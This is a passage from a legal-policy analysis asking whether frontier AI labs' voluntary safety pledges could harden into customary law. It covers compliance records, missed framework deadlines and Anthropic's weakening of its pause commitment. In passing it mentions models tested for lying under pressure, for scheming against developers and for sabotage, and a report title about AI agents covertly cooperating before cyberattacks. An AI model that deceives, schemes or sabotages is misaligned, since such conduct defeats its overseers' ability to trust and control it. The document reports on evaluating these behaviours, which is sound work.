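The survey replies that the legitimacy argument would make every person a lawmaker, because international law also binds individuals in some respects. States have a special claim to consent because they are sovereign and, at least in theory, represent their people. There is little evidence for the compliance argument. Geneva Call, an organisation that persuades armed groups to accept humanitarian rules, has reportedly not met a group that refused them because it had been left out of making them. Armed groups are also numerous,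 scattered and short-lived, so involving today's groups would hardly give later ones a sense of ownership.

The practical objections mostly don't apply to frontier labs. There are few labs, they are easy to identify, they have legal departments, and several have lasted longer than many rebel movements. But the legitimacy argument is also weaker for labs, because international custom does not yet impose these duties on them and they can easily get a hearing from governments. The labs wrote their own safety frameworks, so if the ownership argument is right that actors keep rules they write, labs should have unusually good records of keeping theirs.

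Counting companies' conduct toward custom also carries a risk. The survey accepts that if the practice of armed groups counted, their bad conduct would have to count along with the good, and it warns that this could weaken existing protections. The same would be true of companies. A lab that dropped a promise would be helping to undo the rule as well as breaking it, and the people the rule protects would have no equivalent say.

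### How bankers' rules became law

Other scholarship describes private rules that became law without ever being international custom. *Bottom-Up Lawmaking Through a Pluralist Lens* (Levit 2008) argues that much international law begins as everyday commercial practice. Levit's best-developed example is the letter of credit, which *A Bottom-Up Approach to International Lawmaking* (Levit 2005) describes in detail. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the bank receives documents showing that the sale has gone ahead as agreed. It lets strangers in different countries trade without having to trust each other.

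American banks wanted other countries to accept their letters of credit, so in the 1920s they lobbied the International Chamber of Commerce, a private business association, to write down standard banking practice. The first rules appeared in 1933 and became widely accepted after a revision in 1951. The Chamber has since revised them about once a decade to keep up with the trade. A commission made up mostly of bankers drafts the rules, publishes opinions on what they mean and must approve the decisions of the experts who settle disputes under them.

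A Texas case from 2000 shows how much weight the bankers' rules had gained in court. An American exporter sold a chemical to a Chinese buyer under a letter of credit that contained several errors, including a misspelled port. The Bank of China refused to pay because of discrepancies in the documents. A federal court applied the bankers' rules, interpreted them using an opinion from the bankers' commission, and held that the bank had to pay. Obvious typing errors did not justify refusal, and the bank had not given proper notice of refusal within the seven banking days the rules allowed.

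Levit wrote that customary international law is still made by states and usually consists of general norms, not technical rules. She did not conclude that bankers had created it. The bankers' rules bound the Bank of China because the letter of credit named them as the governing rules and because the Texas commercial code required the court to look at standard banking practice. Her other examples also depended on someone with legal authority. For example, government export credit agencies wrote an agreement on lending terms that they called a "Gentlemen's Agreement", and it acquired legal force when a World Trade Organization treaty and European law incorporated it.

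That example helps the case for the labs' pledges in one respect, since it shows that a text that disclaims legal force can still become law later. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua described a similar process in AI regulation, where soft law (written standards that guide conduct without binding anyone) has supplied ideas for statutes. Pasqua also observed that companies' self-imposed rules often lack any means of enforcement. In both accounts, a legislature, a court or a treaty has to make the standards binding.

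The labs resemble Levit's lawmakers in some ways. They are a small group with a shared technical language, and since 2023 some of them have had a shared organization, the Frontier Model Forum. But a bank that handles a letter of credit needs the bank at the other end to apply the same rules, so banks benefit from uniform rules in every transaction. A lab gains much less when a rival adopts the same danger threshold. The labs also have no body like the bankers' commission to give authoritative answers about what a framework requires.

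The export credit rules had a similar escape clause. A member could offer better terms than the rules allowed if it notified the others and gave them the chance to match its offer. This worked well enough because the members mainly wanted protection from being undercut. If labs matched each other's departures from a safety rule, competition would be fair but the public would be less safe.

Levit acknowledged a version of this problem. Bottom-up lawmaking works because the clubs are close-knit and secretive, yet their rules end up affecting people outside. Before her article, researchers had no access to the rules of one group of export credit insurers. Opening such a club to outsiders may destroy the homogeneity that made it effective. In a later article, Levit suggested that we may focus too much on legitimacy, because the process itself may correct many of the defects. That may be right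 for banks and insurers, which lose business if their rules stop working, but it is much less reassuring when a bad rule harms people who never dealt with the company.

Some critics doubt that merchants' customs are as settled as this literature assumes. Levit compares her examples to the law merchant, the body of commercial rules that traders are supposed to have developed among themselves. In *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), the American legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found that when trade associations in hay, grain, textiles and silk tried to write their customs down, members often disagreed about what the customs were, even on fairly basic terms. Two labs that both say they "test for severe risks" may likewise disagree about what that means.

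### Trade usage: who would be the parties?

Domestic law lets private practice bind private firms, chiefly through contracts. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that American states have adopted for commercial transactions, calls such a practice a "usage of trade" in section 1-303. People in a place, vocation or trade must follow it so regularly "as to justify an expectation that it will be observed" in the deal in question. The party that relies on the usage must prove it as a fact. A court can then use it to interpret the contract or add a term, but the contract's express terms override it if the two conflict.

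Article 9 of the UN convention on international sales of goods has a similar rule. Unless they agree otherwise, the parties accept any usage that they "knew or ought to have known" and that traders of that kind widely know and regularly observe.

This test is much easier to meet than the one for international custom. The practice doesn't have to be old, and the American version doesn't require anyone to have felt obliged to follow it. English law is stricter. In *General Reinsurance v Fennia Patria* (1983), a dispute between insurers, the Court of Appeal distinguished what a market habitually does as a courtesy from what it does because the other side has a binding right to it. Only the second adds a term to a contract. That requirement is very close to the acceptance as law needed for international custom.

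Suppose a hospital group buys access to a frontier model and then discovers that the lab has never published a safety framework. To argue that publication is a usage of the trade, the group would first have to show that the practice is regularly observed in the trade. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. A good deal would depend on how the court defined the trade, because publication is close to universal among the largest American labs but rare among all firms that sell AI models.

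The hospital would then need to show that it could expect publication as part of *this* purchase, which would be difficult because a lab publishes its framework to everyone, whether or not the hospital buys anything. The hospital would also struggle to show what it had lost, and the lab's standard terms might expressly exclude any such usage. The Code and the convention may not even apply, since they deal mainly with goods and online access to a model looks more like a service. The hospital might then have to rely on the similar rule in general contract law.

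Other pairs of parties don't fit much better. A cloud company that resells a lab's models has more at stake, but it can write a safety clause into the contract, as Anthropic planned in its first framework to do with its distributors. A government that buys AI services can do the same. The labs sell each other little that a duty to publish could attach to. The Seoul commitments are hard to treat as a contract between labs and governments, since the governments gave nothing in return.

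The people with the strongest interest in the rule are those whom a dangerous model might harm, and most of them have no contract with the lab. Even a successful argument from trade usage would therefore give the right to complain to the lab's contracting parties rather than to most of the people at risk. Securing model weights would be a somewhat better candidate for a trade usage than publishing a framework, because a customer who has paid for a customised model loses something if a thief copies it.

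### Local custom in England

The English law of local custom allows a practice to bind people without a contract. A custom can give the inhabitants of a particular place a right that the general law doesn't recognise, such as a right to play sports on someone else's field. The claimant must show that the custom is reasonable, certain, continuous and peaceable, and that people have exercised it openly and without asking permission. It must also date from "time immemorial", which a medieval statute fixed at 1189. Courts usually presume that a long-standing practice is old enough unless somebody proves it cannot be. In *Simpson v Wells* (1872), a man claimed a customary right to put up a refreshment stall on a footpath during a hiring fair, and lost because fairs of that kind began only in the fourteenth century.

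The labs' practices began more than eight hundred years too late to count as local custom in English law, and they do not belong to any one locality. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s gave the classic list of requirements, also said that a custom must be compulsory. In his example, a custom that all the inhabitants must pay towards the upkeep of a bridge is good, but a custom that each contributes as he pleases is no custom at all. A safety rule differs from a voluntary commitment in the same way.

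### Using the test as an analogy

The customary test can therefore apply to labs only by analogy. One can put labs in the place of states and ask whether they behave alike, how they explain their departures from the shared practice, and whether they treat that practice as an obligation. Even if labs met this test, the result would not be customary international law, and no court could enforce it on that basis. The literal test still applies to the conduct of governments, so the same event can count differently under each version. A lab's publication of a framework is practice only under the analogy, while a government's demand for one as a matter of law is practice in the literal sense and also evidence of how others see the labs' duties.

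The analogy is still useful because legal systems with very different purposes apply similar tests before treating a habit as binding. A promise that labs follow erratically and regard as optional is unlikely to become binding under any doctrine that derives law from practice. A statute or an express contract might still make it binding, since neither requires a history of practice.

Labs differ from states in ways that weaken the comparison. A new state inherits existing customary law, but a lab founded next year would have made no promises. States also have reasons to police each other that labs lack. A state whose rights at sea are ignored will usually protest, so a failure to protest is informative. A lab suffers no such injury when a rival skips a safety test, and it may not want to invite questions about its own testing. Silence among labs is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared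 rule than silence among states.

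## How consistently have the labs kept their promises?

The labs have kept some of their promises much better than others, and in a few cases outsiders can't tell whether they have kept them. If the test for customary international law is applied to labs instead of states, their conduct has to be both general and consistent. Researchers and campaigners have published several records of that conduct, but a low score in any of them can have different causes. A company may have broken a clear promise, for instance by missing a deadline, made a promise so vague that hardly anything would count as breaking it, or done what it promised where the public can't see. Only a clear breach is evidence against a consistent practice, but vagueness and secrecy leave gaps in the record that don't help prove a custom either.

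### The White House commitments

The most systematic record covers the 2023 White House pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies: the fifteen that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the commitments' text. For example, they split the red-teaming commitment into three indicators, covering internal testing, external testing, and whether the tests addressed all the listed dangers.

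Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 decisions in all. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. The two scorers agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37%, and Apple 13%. The paper also lists Adobe at 37%, but this appears to be an error, because the paper's averages are consistent with a score of 50% for Adobe.

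The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so the two-month head start probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without the pledge.

Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. No company met all three indicators for this commitment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores.

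The eleven companies with zeros may still have guarded their weights. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal security details that could help thieves. Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. The commitment also covers only unreleased weights, so a company that releases its weights has less to protect under it. But five companies published something about how they protect weights, so the need for secrecy can't fully excuse the others.

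The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides child exploitation from detection. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it, because the promise was worded too loosely to support a stricter test.

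The individual indicators are more useful than the totals for testing the candidate rules. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly.

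### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they required a public document by a known date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the 10 February 2025 deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, which had published frameworks, set vague risk thresholds.

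METR asked the simpler question of which companies had published a framework. It compared three frameworks in August 2024, and by March 2025 METR (2025) listed twelve, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Meta is on that list but falls short in The Midas Project's tracker, so whether a company appears to have kept its promise can depend on whether one counts documents or checks their contents.

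In March, one of the twelve frameworks, xAI's, was still a draft consisting largely of placeholders. xAI had met the deadline with that draft and published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In December 2025 METR still counted twelve companies with published safety policies, the same twelve as in March, the month after the deadline. Eight signatories were missing from its list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. The last two had signed only three days before the deadline, which might excuse them for missing it but hardly for still being absent in December.

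The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only some of the signatories and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) still had not published a framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The pledge to publish set a date and a result that anyone could check, so these are broken promises rather than differences of interpretation.

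### Is twelve out of twenty a general practice?

Twelve out of twenty is 60%, which would be weak evidence for most customary rules. But the signatories are an odd group to count, because they include Samsung and IBM but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's best-known AI developers. The "specially affected" actors are presumably the companies that build the most capable models, and the result depends heavily on which companies those are.

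| Companies counted | Published a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All Seoul signatories, December 2025 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The sixteen original signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| American signatories | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Signatories from other countries | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Leading developers in the Future of Life Institute index, June 2026 | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| The American companies among those nine | 5 of 5 | 100% |
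| The Chinese and French companies among those nine | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The index covers five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four others (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai). One could object to counting the last four because their models are some way behind the best. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies.

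Leaving them out makes the practice unanimous, but the five companies that remain all come from one country and are hardly representative. A model developed in Hangzhou or Paris can do as much harm as an equally capable one from San Francisco. It seems more accurate to describe publishing a framework as standard practice among leading American labs, with a few followers in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

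### What the frameworks contain

The frameworks also differ in what they contain. The Seoul pledge called for risk thresholds, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Nine of the twenty signatories, or 45%, had therefore published a framework with capability thresholds, which an if-then commitment needs most. Nine companies described when or how often they would test their models, and seven said they intended to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

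*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, as the researchers acknowledge. The study graded only the documents and did not assess whether companies followed them.

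But they also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most burdensome decisions, including whether to pause development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept them.

In a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both C), and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba scored just under 0.9 (D-). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33.

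These grades are an imperfect measure of whether companies keep their promises. They cover matters outside the Seoul pledge, such as military work, and they include DeepSeek, which never signed it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. The evidence gathered for the reviewers is more useful here than the grades, because it shows which tests each company reported for its main model.

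### Late, missing and disputed reports

Labs usually report their test results in a model card or system card, a document that describes what a model can do and how the company tested it. xAI published its first only when it released its delayed safety framework, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

In that framework, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. This departure is easy to see because the commitment was so precise, and a lab with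 vaguer thresholds could have released the same model without attracting comment.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI has continued to publish cards, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

Whether Google kept its promise is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations before launch.

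Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that for seven days people were using a frontier model whose evaluations Google had not published. If the spokesperson was right about the extra tests, which outsiders cannot check, Google kept its promise to test but published the results a week late.

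Other disputes concern what a framework means, such as the one over whether OpenAI applied the right safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. No independent body exists to settle these disputes before a model is released.

The Future of Life Institute found no reported tests for automated AI research, scheming or manipulation in the documents for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM 5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai and Mistral had agreed at the Seoul summit to assess severe risks before deployment. The two companies may have run tests without reporting them, but there is little public evidence that they did.

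### Companies that never signed or refused

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Neither they nor Z.ai has taken a public position on the EU's Code of Practice, guidelines companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Their silence doesn't amount to acceptance or a clear objection. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China rather than independent leadership on safety. If that is right, even their good conduct is weak evidence of a practice shared with American labs, because domestic law would be enough to explain it.

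Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta openly refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the AI Act. It had already signed the Seoul commitments, and since refusing the Code it has published a fuller framework and risen from sixth to fourth place in the index. Its refusal was therefore an objection to the Code rather than to safety frameworks in general. But it does make it harder to argue that the whole industry already accepts the Code's more demanding parts.

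Mistral, by contrast, signed both texts but published no framework. The Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have an unpublished one. That would not satisfy the Seoul pledge, which required publication. The Meta and Mistral cases suggest that whether a company signs is a poor predictor of what it will do.

### The six candidate rules

The table below rates each rule separately, and none is rated "high". A "high" rating would require something close to the virtually uniform practice that the International Court of Justice demanded in the North Sea cases.

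| Candidate rule | Generality | Consistency | Main problem in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Medium | Medium | Clear breaches by signatories that never published |
| Test before release | Medium | Low to medium | Labs test for different things |
| Publish the results | Medium | Low to medium | Late, thin or missing reports |
| Secure model weights | Unknown | Unknown | Outsiders can't check |
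| Admit outside evaluators | Low to medium | Low | Labs decide who tests, what and when |
| Stop if the risk cannot be controlled | Low | Low | Vague conditions, since weakened |

The labs have kept their promise to publish a framework more consistently than any other. Almost all the leading American labs have published one, and the five in the index have updated theirs over time. This promise would rate higher if more companies outside the United States had published frameworks, or if the frameworks were more similar.

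All five of those labs also test their models for dangerous capabilities, but the tests vary so much that it is hard to identify a common rule. For example, to test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could speed up AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering problems, and left out two that needed internet access. For the same kind of test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 problems that included 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 obstacles that had each held up its staff for at least a day. xAI reported no such test for Grok 4.1. The Future of Life Institute also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic lists them as part of its general process and had run them for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7.

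This resembles the Norwegian fisheries case, in which states all claimed a limit but chose different ones. A rule that labs must do *some* testing before release has fairly good support among the leading labs, but there is very little support for requiring any particular test.

The labs have been less consistent in publishing results than in testing. The leading American labs usually publish long reports, but even these can be hard to use. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refers readers to a report on the previous model for more details of the evaluations. The Chinese companies and Mistral report much less about severe risks.

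Protecting model weights from theft is the clearest case of a promise that outsiders can't check. It is also one of the most widely shared, with measures in eleven of the twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute did not try to assess how companies protect their weights, because they so rarely disclose it. The labs may well be keeping this promise better than any other, since the weights are their most valuable product. But conduct that others can't see does not count as practice under the customary test, and self-interest would explain the labs' conduct without any sense of duty.

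Outside evaluation is common among the three highest-rated labs. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-5.5 for signs that it would scheme against its developers. But the institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of the labs' own safety evaluations, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had used a model widely before outside testing finished. A lab can do that without breaking a promise to test before public release, but the model may be capable of harm while only staff are using it.

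The promise to stop has the weakest record. In December 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment. By the following summer, four of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### How much is still voluntary?

All twelve companies on METR's list had published something by March 2025, before any law required them to. Their early publication is fairly good evidence of a voluntary practice, whatever their motives. Evidence from 2026 is harder to use because California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling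 and colleagues noted that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The Future of Life Institute observed that the five American companies published and updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Some of that improvement may be a response to the law. If the International Law Commission's rule for states is applied to labs by analogy, publishing only because a statute requires it is not evidence of a custom. After 2025, the better evidence of voluntary practice comes from what labs do beyond their legal duties and from companies those laws don't cover.

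Outside evaluation is also becoming less voluntary. The EU Code requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, though the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted exceptions for companies that have already shown a model to be comparably safe or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. In the United States, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had already directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models on national security grounds, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might have consequences.

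It is difficult to say how voluntary the labs' cooperation with the government is, partly because the White House has not published its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Labs may be giving the government more access than they promised, but outsiders can't compare the terms with the original pledges. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the labs comply, outside review could soon become much more common, but it would be hard to credit their voluntary promises for the change.

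## Do withdrawn promises show that no rule exists?

A withdrawn promise doesn't by itself show that no rule exists. Under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, it matters whether the actor pleads an exception or claims to be free to change course, and whether others condemn the departure as a breach. The labs have given both kinds of explanation. xAI and Google replied that they had complied when critics accused them of breaking rules about testing, while Anthropic claimed the right to rewrite its own policy when it gave up its general promise to pause.

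A rollback is a change that removes or weakens a company's published safety commitment. The best-documented one is Anthropic's adoption, on 24 February 2026, of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no general promise to pause. Many other labs had modelled their frameworks on this policy, so Anthropic's reasons for the rollback matter more than most labs' would.

### The promise before 2026

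Anthropic's first policy set out a system of safety levels that, in wording quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. "Implicitly" is an unusual word in a promise, but Anthropic also described the policy more firmly. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company calling it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

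That policy's escape clause covered only extreme emergencies until October 2024, when Anthropic widened it in version 2.0 to cover ordinary competition. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate the risk. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

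In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had fallen short of "the full letter of its requirements" in several ways, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its log of changes. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area weren't designed to give the safety margin that the policy called for. This is fairly good evidence of a rule, because the company checked its conduct against the text and reported the breaches. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

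In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the security standard that went with them. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to guard against. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company could have met the old standard.

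### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were getting close to another threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

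The timing is probably the critics' best evidence, because if a lab relaxes its own rule just before the rule applies, the rule has not constrained anyone. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels, which is at least more honest than waiting and then breaking the policy.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do "regardless of what any other company does" from its recommendations for the whole industry.

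| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 protections | The same or better, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from hackers backed by states | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended to the industry |
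| AI that speeds up AI research | Affirmative case once a model matches an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold; a strong safety argument is a recommendation |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | Public Roadmap of goals that are not hard commitments |
| Assessing overall risk | System cards and occasional reports | Risk Report every three to six months |

The promise to stop remains in an appendix, but it covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will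 delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay until it succeeds.

None of these cases covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. PC Gamer slightly overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic had dropped explicit references to pausing. Anthropic still promises delay in these cases, but the conditions are so narrow that the promise may never apply.

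Anthropic added other duties in exchange. In each Risk Report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge a serious risk even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If it relies on that comparison to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

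Under these terms, Anthropic could publish a finding that one of its models was seriously dangerous and still proceed after explaining why. Ee and O'Brien noticed nearly the same gap in the 2023 White House commitments.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all AI developers. If one careful lab pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The pause could then leave the world less safe.

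In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

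A company acting alone may also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The collective-action argument depends on a prediction that rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted the joint action Anthropic says it wants. The argument also became decisive only in 2026, although Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it approached the higher levels, but that they weren't.

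For the customary test, the most revealing part of Anthropic's argument is an aside. After describing the danger of pausing while careless rivals continue, it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". Its policy already had an escape clause for that situation. If Anthropic had waited and invoked the clause, it would have been defending a departure as an exception, which would have tended to confirm the promise. Instead, it rewrote the promise before the exception applied, on the ground that the policy was a "living document". Anthropic was claiming the freedom to change its policy, which counts against a duty to stop.

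### Did Anthropic break a promise?

According to Williams and Freund, critics complain that Anthropic let people believe its commitment to pause was binding and did not correct them, so people now have less reason to trust the commitments that replaced it. How strong the original commitment was is still disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, called the old commitments to pause "implied", while others argue that they were firmer than the company now suggests.

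Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more favourable. They thought it unlikely that the company would have paused anyway. If it had kept the promise and later relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They therefore preferred a company that was open about what it would not do.

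Williams and Freund still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. They also feared that other labs would treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

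Anthropic amended its policy rather than breaching it, since every version has let the board make changes. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it doesn't support the claim that the promise was becoming law. A commitment that a company can repeal whenever it becomes burdensome is closer to a plan than a duty. A state, by contrast, cannot leave a customary rule by a vote of its own cabinet once the rule has formed.

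Under the Nicaragua reasoning, condemnation by others can support a rule, and the critics treated the change as a kind of breach. But they were mostly researchers and commentators, and they accused Anthropic of bad faith rather than of breaking the law. A complaint from a rival lab that had kept its own promise to pause would be better evidence that a rule exists.

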